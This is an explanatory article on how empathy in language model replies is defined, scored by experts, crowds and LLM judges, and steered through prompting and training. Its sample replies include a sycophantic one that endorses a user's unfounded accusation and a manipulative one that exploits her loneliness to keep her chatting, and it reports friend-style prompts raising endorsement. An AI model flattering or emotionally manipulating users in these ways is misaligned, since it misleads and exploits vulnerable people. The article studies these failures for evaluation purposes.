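# Measuring and steering empathy in language models

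## What empathy means in a written reply

Empathy is the ability to grasp what another person is feeling and respond to it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write replies to people who are grieving, frightened or lonely. Many readers find those replies empathic, and developers can make them more or less so. To judge whether a change is an improvement, developers need to know what changed, because "empathy" covers several qualities and a reply can have some without the others.

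Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "My sister missed my graduation. She has never cared about me." A model might produce any of these:

- Naming: "I'm so sorry. That must have hurt."
- Interpreting: "You wanted her to see you do this. Her empty seat probably felt like proof of something you've suspected for years."
- Asking: "Has she told you why she wasn't there? How was the rest of the day for you?"
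- Agreeing: "You're right. She doesn't care about you, and she never has."
- Clinging: "Please don't log off while you're hurting like this. Your sister wasn't there for you, but I always am."

A user in a bad moment might well like the agreeing reply best.

### Understanding, feeling and helping

When most people call a reply empathic, they have in mind naming, interpreting and asking. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022) gives nearly the same advice to people who answer strangers' posts: react with emotion ("I feel sorry for you"), show understanding ("This must be terrifying"), and explore ("Are you feeling alone right now?"). EPITOME, a scoring rubric that several later studies use, has the same three parts.

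Psychologists usually distinguish cognitive empathy, which means working out what someone feels and why, from affective empathy, which means responding to the feeling with feeling. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues point out in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that either can occur alone. A line from a case file, "client feels rejected by sister", identifies the feeling correctly but has no warmth. The reply "Oh no, that's awful, sending hugs!" is warm, but it could answer almost any bad news, so it doesn't show that the writer understood what the person feels or why.

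Some researchers say affective empathy requires sharing the other person's emotion, and reading a chatbot's output can't establish whether it does. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, define it instead as the capacity to produce a reply that suits the other person's state. This definition can be applied to a model, and they used it to study a small one, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The classifier picked the right emotion out of ten for 63.6% of new descriptions, compared with 54.6% for a classifier given only the words and 10% for guessing, so the activations added some information, but not a great deal. They then measured how closely a text's activations lined up with the emotion. The average alignment fell from 0.239 for users' messages to 0.125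 for the model's replies, with the steepest drops for anger and fury.

The experiment supports measuring recognition and response separately. The drop does not show a failure of empathy, because a good reply to a furious person is rarely furious.

*Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) uses "compassionate empathy" to mean understanding and sharing someone's feelings and also being moved to help if needed. The motive to help is harder to make sense of in a machine than understanding is, because concern for others involves a willingness to spend time or resources on them, as *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024) notes. In a written reply, compassion can show only as an attempt to help the person. The clinging reply makes no such attempt. It reflects an accurate understanding that the user feels abandoned but plays on that feeling, much as con artists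 use cognitive empathy to manipulate people.

One definition is based on what a model does rather than how it words its reply. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) defines "empathy in action" as the willingness to leave a requested goal to address an observed need, even if the goal is then not met. In one test scenario, a model tasked with collecting coins comes across someone being harassed. Similarly, the graduate might ask the chatbot to format her thank-you cards and mention halfway through that her sister never came and she can't stop crying. A model that puts the cards aside and attends to her shows empathy in action, even if its language is plain. Writing "So sorry to hear that!" and continuing to adjust margins would express some empathy but wouldn't meet this definition.

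### Warmth, validation and endorsement

Warmth is the degree to which a text leads readers to infer friendly and trustworthy intent. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes instructions for making existing replies warmer by using contractions, saying "we", writing as if to a trusted friend, and offering reassurance, while leaving every fact unchanged. A model could follow most of these instructions without understanding the user, even in an answer about a spreadsheet formula. But the instructions also call for acknowledging and validating the user's feelings, so a model trained on such rewrites learns to respond to feelings as well as to use a friendly tone.

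Validation means saying that a person's feelings are understandable, while endorsement means agreeing with the person's account of what happened or who is to blame. A reply to the graduate could do either, because she describes an event that plainly hurt her and then makes a claim about her sister's lifelong attitude. The reply "Anyone would be hurt by that; I don't know why she stayed away" validates her hurt without endorsing the claim. "She doesn't care, and you should be used to it by now" endorses the claim but dismisses her hurt.

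When someone reports that a model has become more empathic, the most important distinction is between acknowledging a person's hurt and endorsing their accusation, and researchers do not always keep to it. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) sorted models' replies with an established coding scheme in which "validation" means affirming that the person's perspective is reasonable. That perspective can include both the hurt and the accusation. Two human annotators barely agreed on when the label applied, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model that did most of the coding applied the label more freely than either annotator, and found validation in 55.7% of one model's turns. Some of those turns were probably endorsement, but the share is unknown.

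Scoring instructions can also blur the line. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against a written rubric, and told it not to confuse empathy with correctness, safety or detail. That makes sense if the aim is to isolate empathy, but it also means that a kindly worded version of the agreeing reply could claim to know how the sister really feels without losing points.

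### When support turns into flattery or pressure

Sycophancy is favouring a user's beliefs or self-image over accuracy or good judgement. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a view of herself; the reply moves toward that cue; and the move compromises truthfulness, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Warmth, validation and empathy do not count as sycophancy on their own.

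The agreeing reply meets all three. The user has offered a belief, and the reply adopts it based only on a single missed ceremony, without mentioning any other explanation. The naming reply acknowledges her hurt without saying anything inaccurate, so it isn't sycophantic. Agreeing wouldn't be sycophantic either if she had written that her sister told her outright "I don't care about you", because it would then be a fair reading of the evidence. Sycophancy can also be cold, as when a model curtly confirms a wrong diagnosis because the user sounded sure of it.

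The last condition is the hard one to judge because nobody can look up whether the sister cares. A rater has to decide whether the reply examined the claim as much as it should have, and reasonable raters will differ. Li and colleagues tried their test on 48 items and consider the result preliminary.

Manipulation influences a person by exploiting her emotions or weaknesses rather than by giving her reasons. The clinging reply is manipulative because it offers the user's loneliness as the reason to keep typing, even though almost nothing it says is false. The sister was absent, the chatbot is always available, and the reply never says that the sister doesn't care.

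Users can feel manipulated by misplaced sympathy. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 people who had found chatbots empathic. A few objected to sympathy offered after the chatbot had botched a task; one complained that "it focuses on my emotional reaction" and passes over the error. The interviews are good evidence of how misplaced empathy comes across, but a user's suspicion is not enough for a formal test of manipulation.

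### Expressed, perceived and felt empathy

People who argue about whether a chatbot "has" empathy often mean different things by the word. Expressed empathy is wording in a reply that acknowledges someone's feelings, shows understanding of them or explores them, regardless of what the author thinks or feels. Perceived empathy is how much a reader feels understood and cared for. Felt empathy would be something the system itself experiences.

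The empathy readers perceive in a reply depends partly on who they think wrote it, not only on what the text expresses. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, gave each of 1,454 people one patient's question from an online forum and one reply, written by either a physician or ChatGPT. They varied the named author independently of the actual one. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.65 out of 5 for empathy when readers believed a physician had written them and 3.30 when they believed a chatbot had; physicians' replies averaged 2.58 and 2.33. So the believed author changed the rating by about 0.3 points, and the actual text changed it by about a full point. Coders who did not know who had written each reply found more validation and reassurance in ChatGPT's replies, which helps explain their higher ratings. But the features they coded accounted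 for only 22% of the variation in how empathic readers found those replies.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found a similar label effect. Readers rated advice labeled "human" 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than advice labeled "AI". In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between a human's response and an AI's, both honestly labeled. People mostly chose the human response, but rated the AI responses higher when they chose them.

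A reply can also contain the right words and still not seem empathetic to the person receiving it. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a technology company rated a chatbot's replies in their own conversations. When one employee called a list of seven productivity tips overwhelming, the chatbot apologised and supplied another list. The employee found the empathy superficial, though an outside rater might have given credit for the apology.

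Wenger and colleagues hold that AI has no emotional experience. They report that critics call its empathy fake, even deceptive, while others answer that what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed did not believe that a chatbot shared their emotions or cared about them, but they valued its understanding anyway, and almost all said they told it more when it seemed empathic. Experiments on measuring and steering empathy examine what models write and how readers perceive it, so they do not settle whether a model feels anything.

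### Raising and lowering it

Developers have four main means of control.

- Prompting puts an instruction, such as "respond as a supportive friend", in front of the conversation and leaves the model itself unchanged.
- Fine-tuning on examples continues a model's training on replies that have the wanted quality, so that it comes to write that way without an instruction.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely.
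- Activation steering adds a fixed vector v to the model's activations h while it writes, h′ = h + λv, where the steering strength λ sets the size of the push and its sign sets the direction.

Even a simple prompt can change more than one quality of a reply. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared prompts for a friend-like and a therapist-like manner with the default. The friend prompt made replies more soothing by 0.35 standard deviations and raised endorsement by 0.21. The therapist prompt made them more soothing by 0.48 but lowered endorsement by 0.10. Measuring only how soothing the replies were would have missed the difference in endorsement.

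Controlling how much empathy a model shows is more useful than maximizing it, mainly because people want different amounts at different times. In the study by Suh and colleagues, participants rated how much empathy they wanted before each conversation on a three-point scale, and they asked for about 0.7 points more for personal issues than for information tasks. Afterwards, they judged empathy relevant to only 45.9% of the chatbot's turns. Interviews by Cao and colleagues also found that people's wishes varied. One man wanted empathy when he asked how to handle grief after his father's death, but was put off when it resurfaced in the same chat while he was looking for a quick answer. Others wanted none in research or work tasks, which would include most requests to fix code. One participant worried that an empathic chatbot would tell him he was fine as he was when he was trying to change.

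*Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (Randhawa, Raza and colleagues, 2026) examines when a patient's question calls for empathy. Under its scheme, a routine or purely factual question should get a factual answer, while severe distress, a serious symptom or worry about a relative warrants an emotional reaction. Distressing uncertainty about one's health calls for an expression of understanding, even if the patient never mentions a feeling. Two annotators trained on 200 questions, then independently labelled another 1,296. Their agreement was 0.52 on whether an emotional reaction was warranted and 0.40 on whether an expression of understanding was, so developers have only a rough standard for training a model to decide when to show empathy.

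## Scoring empathy: experts, crowds and language models as judges

To find out whether a change has made a model more empathic, researchers need to score its replies. They can have raters check the text against a rubric, ask recipients how a reply made them feel, or let people choose who answers them. These methods can give different results for the same replies, so a claim that a model "gained empathy" is hard to interpret without knowing which score rose.

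### The EPITOME rubric

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPITOME, a framework for scoring empathy in strangers' replies to posts on mental health forums. A rater scores each reply separately on three features, giving 0 if the feature is absent, 1 if it is weak and 2 if it is strong. The paper's examples are all replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

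- Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" scores 1 because it only hints at concern. "I feel really sad for you" names the emotion and scores 2.
- Interpretations communicate an understanding of what the person feels or is going through. "I understand how you feel" scores 1, and "This must be terrifying" scores 2. Describing a similar experience of one's own also scores 2.
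- Explorations ask about feelings and experiences that the post leaves out. "What happened?" scores 1 because it would fit any post, while "Are you feeling alone right now?" scores 2.

Replies that only give advice, state facts or insult the person score 0 throughout. Sharma and colleagues add the three scores for a total out of 6. A rater might score the five replies to the graduate whose sister missed the ceremony like this:

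| Reply | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Interpreting | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Asking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreeing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinging | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Raters could dispute some of these scores. Some would give the asking reply a 2 because "How was the rest of the day for you?" is specific enough, and the agreeing reply arguably deserves a 0, since it repeats the user's claim without mentioning how she feels. But the clinging reply would probably still come second, because it names her hurt and hints at concern, and EPITOME has no penalty for pressing her to stay.

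Endorsing the accusation doesn't lower the score either. "I'm so sorry. It must hurt to know she has never cared about you" accepts the accusation in full and would still score 4, the same as the naming reply.

Sharma and colleagues had eight crowd workers, trained by phone and with feedback on practice posts, score 10,143 pairs of posts and replies. They trained a classifier on those scores and ran it on 235,000 exchanges from TalkLife, a peer-support network, where the average reply scored 1.09 out of 6. Posters gave 45% more likes to replies that strongly expressed empathy than to replies that expressed none. But replies with strong explorations, meaning questions to the poster, got 44% fewer likes than replies with none, and 47% more responses. Perhaps people answer a good question instead of liking it. Training a model to get likes could therefore easily lead it to ask fewer questions.

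### Agreement beyond chance

A score is not worth much if the next rater would give a different one. Suppose two raters check 100 replies for interpretations, and each finds them in 20. They disagree about 20 replies: ten that only the first rater marked and ten that only the second did. Agreement of 80% sounds good. But interpretations are rare here, and two raters who each marked 20 replies at random would disagree about only 32 on average. Cohen's kappa (κ) compares the two numbers:

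κ = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement = 1 − 20/32 = 0.375

So the raters disagreed a little over a third less often than they would have by guessing. For scales with more than two points, researchers often use a weighted kappa that counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts four times as much as one between 0 and 1.

The crowd workers who scored the forum posts reached an average kappa of 0.69, which is high for empathy. This agreement shows that they applied the rubric in the same way, but not that their scores were right, because people with the same training can make the same mistakes.

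### Experts, crowd workers and three language models

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared experts, crowds and language models as judges of the same material. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026, but the agreement figures below are from the preprint.

The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, 200 in all. In each conversation one side describes a problem and the other offers support. Each dataset has its own scoring framework, and together the frameworks contain 21 questions.

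| Framework | Conversations | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats between crowd workers about a bad experience | 3, on empathy, relevance and fluency |
| EPITOME | Reddit mental health posts with one reply each | 3, as above |
| Perceived Empathy | Written replies to a stranger's account of a difficult situation | 9, such as how understood or cared for the person would feel |
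| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about trouble at work | 6, on three good habits and three bad ones |

The bad habits are giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing the other person's emotions. People wrote all the supportive messages, although in Lend an Ear a language model played the person with the problem.

The experts were three of the study's authors: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar one of them had trained. Each gave 1,050 ratings after only a brief overview of the frameworks, so experts who had worked out shared coding rules beforehand would probably agree more. Most of the 2,844 crowd ratings came with the original datasets. The LLM judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each received a guide to empathic communication, three examples with expert scores, one conversation and one question, and had to answer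 with a number.

Pairs of experts agreed with each other at a median weighted kappa of 0.58 across the 21 questions. Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.60, and the crowd's was 0.33. *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) concluded that the models judged almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts.

That is true on average, but the comparison favours Gemini. The researchers compared each expert with another expert, whereas they compared Gemini with the median of all three, which is easier to match because it smooths out individual quirks. For the same reason, *What Users Cannot See* warns against treating its own judges' agreement with averaged expert ratings as evidence that they outperform human raters. Gemini had also seen how these particular experts score. Its 0.60 against the experts' 0.58 therefore does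 not show that it judges empathy better than an expert does.

Part of the problem with the crowd workers was that they scored too generously. They gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and found strong interpretations in 50% of the Reddit conversations, against 20% for the experts. In one chat, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as everybody's. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the other three classed it as validation, encouragement to say more, and a demonstration of understanding. Untrained raters also tend to miss endorsement. More training might help, but the crowd workers who scored the Reddit posts had already had up to an hour of it.

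### What the experts themselves dispute

Agreement between experts, averaged over the three pairs, was 0.44 for Empathetic Dialogues, 0.55 for both EPITOME and Lend an Ear, and 0.61 for Perceived Empathy. The preprint's text gives lower averages for the first two frameworks it lists, but those figures match only one pair of experts. Agreement varied more within each framework than between frameworks. This table gives the median agreement for the three expert pairs, followed by Gemini's and the crowd's agreement with the experts' median score.

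| Question | Expert pairs | Gemini | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
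| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agree on whether a reply contains concrete elements, such as a question or a piece of advice, but much less on whether it shows understanding, which most people would consider central to empathy.

The experts' disagreement over interpretations seems to come from one person applying a different standard, not from carelessness. Two of the experts agreed with each other at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. Raters can learn a common standard. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), psychology students trained on a shared coding scheme agreed well with a language model on interpretations, at 0.75 on a related measure of agreement. Agreement was lowest on emotional reactions, at 0.60. How well judges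 agree therefore depends on the instructions and training as well as on the concept.

Even a shared standard can be a poor one, and the frameworks disagree about what good support is. Suppose a reply to the graduate includes "My sister skipped my wedding, and it crushed me." EPITOME counts sharing a similar experience as a strong interpretation, but Lend an Ear treats turning the conversation to oneself as a fault. A developer who trained a model to tell such stories could raise its score on one framework and lower it on the other. The story would also be untrue if a chatbot told it.

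Expert agreement limits what a judge's score can mean. Raters' occasional mistakes average out over thousands of replies, but disagreement about what counts as understanding remains however many replies they score. An LLM judge that matches an expert panel's median score on interpretations has learned to predict that panel's scores, and another panel might score the same replies differently. Scores for cognitive empathy also tend to separate replies only coarsely, which makes small gains even harder to interpret.

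Asking more questions doesn't necessarily provide more information. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, the experts' ratings were largely predictable from their ratings on the others. A model that improves on "understood", "seen" and "accepted" may therefore have made only one improvement.

High accuracy figures can also hide weak agreement. Researchers often split a scale into "high" and "low" and report F1, a measure of how well a judge finds the "high" cases without raising false alarms. Kumar and colleagues could get a perfect F1 on every Perceived Empathy question by choosing where to split the seven-point scale, even though most kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6.

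### Relying on a language model as the judge

LLM judges are cheap enough to score every reply a model writes during an experiment, and they agree with experts more closely than crowd workers do. They also have weaknesses that an average kappa does not show.

The 0.17 for dismissing emotions is the most worrying number in the table, and GPT-4o and Claude did no better. Dismissals may be uncommon, and kappa can be low when nearly every reply falls into the same category, but the experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations. A judge that misses dismissals could give a good score to a model that politely dismisses people's emotions.

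A language model judge's scores also depend on the opinions in its prompt. Kumar and colleagues' guide advises supporters to express "non-abandonment" with phrases such as "I'm not going anywhere; I care about you." This is reasonable advice for a friend, but including it in a prompt for judging chatbots could raise the scores of clingy replies.

Language models may also favour text written by language models. Kumar and colleagues' results can't settle this, because their study scored only replies written by people. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, discusses earlier findings that LLM judges can recognise and favour their own writing, and that clinical judges may prefer AI-written answers partly for their length and style. To isolate the bias, the study keeps an answer fixed and changes only the judge. Anyone who uses one model to score another's empathy should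 run a similar check.

It also helps to test a judge's scores against human preferences. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people practised supporting a language model that played someone in trouble. An LLM judge scored their messages on the six Lend an Ear questions. Compared with no feedback, feedback from an AI coach raised scores for encouraging elaboration by 0.59 standard deviations and for validating emotions by 0.47. Since the coach taught much the same principles that the judge scored, participants could have just learned to write what the judge scored highly. But independent raters who compared pairs of conversations also tended to find the improved behaviour more empathic, which makes the gains more convincing. Participants who described themselves as more empathic did not write more empathic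 messages, which supports distinguishing expressed empathy from felt empathy.

### What recipients report and whom they choose

All the judges so far were reading someone else's conversation. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies they got, so Kumar and colleagues could compare the judges' ratings with theirs. On the six questions that recipients had answered, agreement with them was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts, so an expert's high rating was almost no guide to how the recipient felt.

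Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd did better partly because both recipients and crowd workers gave inflated scores. Recipients mostly answered 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps out of politeness, which leaves little variation to predict. Recipients may also value an effort to help that experts, following a rubric, ignore.

Readers who are not the recipients usually prefer AI replies to human ones. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three language models' replies to 101 Reddit posts averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, while replies by people with a psychology background averaged 3.71. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that readers preferred AI replies to those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each reply.

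Wenger and colleagues ran four studies of how people choose between human and AI replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply from that source and rated it on seven-point scales. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and ChatGPT wrote the AI replies. The third study used replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, including some written by crisis responders. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. Hours later, they received replies to up to two of those situations, from either ChatGPT or a stranger recruited online.

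| Study | Participants | Chose the human | AI's lead on empathy | AI's lead on feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 (combined rating) | – |
| 2. Imagined situations | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3. Selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4. Participants' own situations | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The preference for humans is consistent but modest. In the first study, participants chose the human about 11 times out of 20, and a quarter of them chose the AI most of the time. The AI's lead in empathy ratings depends heavily on which people's replies it is compared with. It led research assistants by more than 0.8 points, but its lead over selected replies was only about 0.2.

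Participants also rated only the replies they had chosen. They might have picked the AI for situations where they expected it to do well, and in the fourth study each person's two replies answered different problems. The ratings therefore do not isolate the quality of the writing. The questions asked only about favourable qualities, so the ratings would not have shown whether a comforting reply was also slightly creepy.

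One theory is that people choose human empathy, despite rating the replies lower, because the effort it takes shows that the recipient matters. Participants did give higher ratings to replies that seemed effortful, and in the second and third studies this link was stronger for human replies. But in all four studies they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have meant this literally, or they may have answered as though the AI were a person. Wenger and colleagues also point out that people avoid AI advice on many subjects, so the preference for humans may have little to do with empathy.

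In real life, most people can turn to someone they know. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that he might accept less skilful empathy from a close friend because of their relationship. The studies did not test this, because every human who replied was a stranger. Participants still chose the humans more often.

### The same kind of reply under two labels

People might choose a human because they expect a human to write a better reply. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* by having AI write every reply. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, they varied whether people believed their reply came from a human or an AI. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and then read a reply. The same model followed the same instructions for both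 groups, but participants who thought a human had written their reply found it more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a different model and 272 participants. Replies labelled as human averaged 9.15 out of 10 for empathy and those labelled as AI averaged 8.46, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The AI label made an AI's replies seem less empathic, but both groups still found them very empathic. Ruben and colleagues found a similar pattern with medical questions.

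Labelling a reply as human or AI matters more for some kinds of empathy than others. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants in the study by Rubin and colleagues rated replies that focused on understanding nearly the same under either label. They rated replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them higher when the label was human. This makes sense because a reader can check from the words alone whether "You wanted her to see you do this" is right, while "I'm so sorry" only has value if the writer is sorry. Both sentences score 2 on EPITOME, whoever wrote them.

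Some participants would rather wait for a human reply than get an AI's reply immediately. A few chose to wait just so that a human would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply, so scoring the text of replies cannot capture what they wanted.

### What each kind of score measures

If a developer adjusts a model and its average EPITOME score rises from 2 to 4, a sound judge has detected a real increase in expressed empathy. The replies now contain more of the features in the rubric, such as expressions of concern, statements of understanding and questions. The higher score doesn't show whether users feel better understood. Expert scores matched recipients' own poorly, so the developer would have to ask the users. Both versions of the model should carry the same label in that test, or the answers will partly reflect what users think of AI.

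Choices measure how much people value a source, including what they believe about it before reading its response. They might keep choosing humans however well the model writes. If they start choosing the model more often, the reason could be better understanding, but it could also be speed, availability or flattery.

Recipients' ratings come closest to measuring perceived empathy, but we can't tell from them whether a reply was good for the person. The graduate might give the agreeing reply full marks because it made her feel validated, even if it didn't help her.

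## Comfort and agreement measured separately

A developer can't tell from a single empathy score whether a reply comforted the graduate or just took her side. *What Users Cannot See* scores comfort and agreement separately, and also scores whether a reply offers another way of looking at what happened.

### Nine behaviours in three groups

The rubric covers nine things a reply to a distressed person can do. The examples below are possible replies to the graduate.

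| Group | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | "Of course that hurt." |
| Soothe | Regulatory containment (calming) | "You don't have to work this out tonight." |
| Soothe | Esteem support | "You worked hard for that degree." |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | "Could something have kept her away that you don't know about?" |
| Reframe | Psychoeducation | "When people feel rejected, they often remember every earlier slight." |
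| Reframe | Moral discordance | "Missing one ceremony doesn't make her a bad sister." |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | "She stayed away because she doesn't care about you." |
| Endorse | Moral concordance | "It was wrong of her not to come." |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | "I'm furious just reading this." |

A judge first decides whether each behaviour is present. An absent behaviour scores 0, and a present one scores from 1 to 4 for strength, based on the strongest sentence in the reply. For appraisal endorsement, a hedged "It does look as if she wasn't thinking of you" would score 2, "She clearly has no respect for you" would score 3, and a flat statement that the sister doesn't care and never will would score 4. Each group's score is the average of its three behaviours. Asking about presence first helps show whether two raters disagree because one missed a behaviour or because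 one thought it was milder.

The lowest level of the appraisal endorsement scale may inflate the count of replies that endorse the user's account. Level 1 describes a reply that only restates the user's interpretation and attributes it to her, such as "So to you it felt deliberate." That isn't agreement, but a worked example in the judges' instructions marks endorsement as present in a sentence of this kind, with a strength of 1. Average scores are affected less, because such a reply adds only one point out of four.

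A factor analysis of 8,930 replies produced the three groups by finding scores that rise and fall together. Soothe and Reframe were somewhat correlated (0.31), but Endorse had almost no correlation with Soothe (0.04) and a weak negative one with Reframe (−0.10). A reply's comfort score therefore barely predicts whether the reply agrees with the user's account, so developers can't use that score to monitor agreement.

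An instruction can still raise both comfort and agreement scores, as telling the model to reply like a friend did. Correlation describes how the scores vary from reply to reply, so it doesn't rule out a change to the model that affects both.

A high Reframe score doesn't always mean that the model challenged the user, either. If the graduate had written "I must have done something to deserve this", the reply "You did nothing wrong" would count as moral discordance because it contradicts her, although its main effect is to comfort. The reply "Yes, you probably drove her away" would count towards Endorse, although it isn't flattery.

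### Replying as a friend or as a therapist

The researchers took 2,991 posts from four Reddit forums, about half from people venting and half from people asking for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times: once with no added instruction, once as the poster's close friend, and once as the poster's licensed therapist. Each role was described in a sentence or two. Two LLM judges from other companies, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies, and the researchers averaged their scores. The table shows how far each role moved the scores from the default, in standard deviations.

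| Role | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Reply length explained most of the therapist's lead on comfort. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no reliable difference in Soothe between the two roles. The same adjustment widened the gap in Endorse from 0.31 to 0.43.

These shifts are modest. All three comforting behaviours appeared in at least 80% of replies, while each endorsing behaviour appeared in 19% to 40%. Friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely than therapist replies to state the user's guesses about motives or outcomes as fact, and 7 points more likely to agree about who was to blame. They were no more likely to heighten the emotion. A reply can calmly tell the graduate that her sister doesn't care, so a developer who searched for angry or dramatic language would miss most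 of the difference.

People who vented got more comfort and more agreement than people who asked for advice. The difference in Endorse was 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.23 after adjusting for features such as the post's topic and negativity. The gap between friend and therapist was also wider for venting. In a larger collection of posts, the same people used much more all-or-nothing language, such as "She has never cared about me," when they vented than when they asked for advice. So the model tended to agree more when people were more likely to overstate their case.

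### What lay readers notice

The researchers then asked 94 American adults to each read one post and its three replies, without telling them that a model had written the replies. The readers applied a simplified version of the rubric and rated how helpful each reply was. The researchers compared the readers' majority verdicts with those of two experts from a university counselling programme.

| Group | Detected when both experts found it | Marked absent when both experts did |
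|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% |

*What Users Cannot See* takes its title from the 60% figure, which is 18 of 30 endorsements. Each endorsement is a single behaviour, so one reply could supply up to three. With so few endorsements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, and lay readers may have been no worse at noticing endorsement than at noticing reframing. They noticed comfort more often, but they also reported it in 41% of the cases where neither expert found any, perhaps because they expected a supportive reply to be comforting.

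The experts' verdicts are an unreliable standard for Endorse. The experts agreed with each other at 0.80 on Soothe but only 0.40 on Endorse, and with 60 replies, the margin of error around the 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The lay readers' average ratings agreed with the experts' average at 0.41. Averaging inflates that figure, but it still suggests that endorsement is hard to judge, with or without training. However, both experts had independently spotted the 30 endorsements, so these were presumably among the clearest, and lay readers still missed 12.

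The large experiment relies on LLM judges, which have the same difficulty. On Endorse, the two judges' agreement was 0.75 with each other but only 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average, possibly because both judges interpret the rubric in a way the experts don't. Still, each of the main differences between roles had the same direction with both judges and in an earlier test with GPT-5.3 and different prompts.

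Lay readers found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, rating the friend 2.87 out of 4, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73. A developer who collected only helpfulness ratings would have had no reason to choose the therapist prompt. But the roles differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation, so their average ratings would have been similar even if readers cared somewhat about endorsement. Comparing the most and least endorsing replies would better test whether endorsement affects helpfulness ratings. The readers were also judging replies to a stranger's problem, and the person with the grievance might value agreement more.

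The researchers suggest that a friend-like model could reinforce a user's interpretation and help a conflict escalate. This is plausible, but they did not measure how the replies affected anyone. They scored only the first reply to each post and did not follow up with users.

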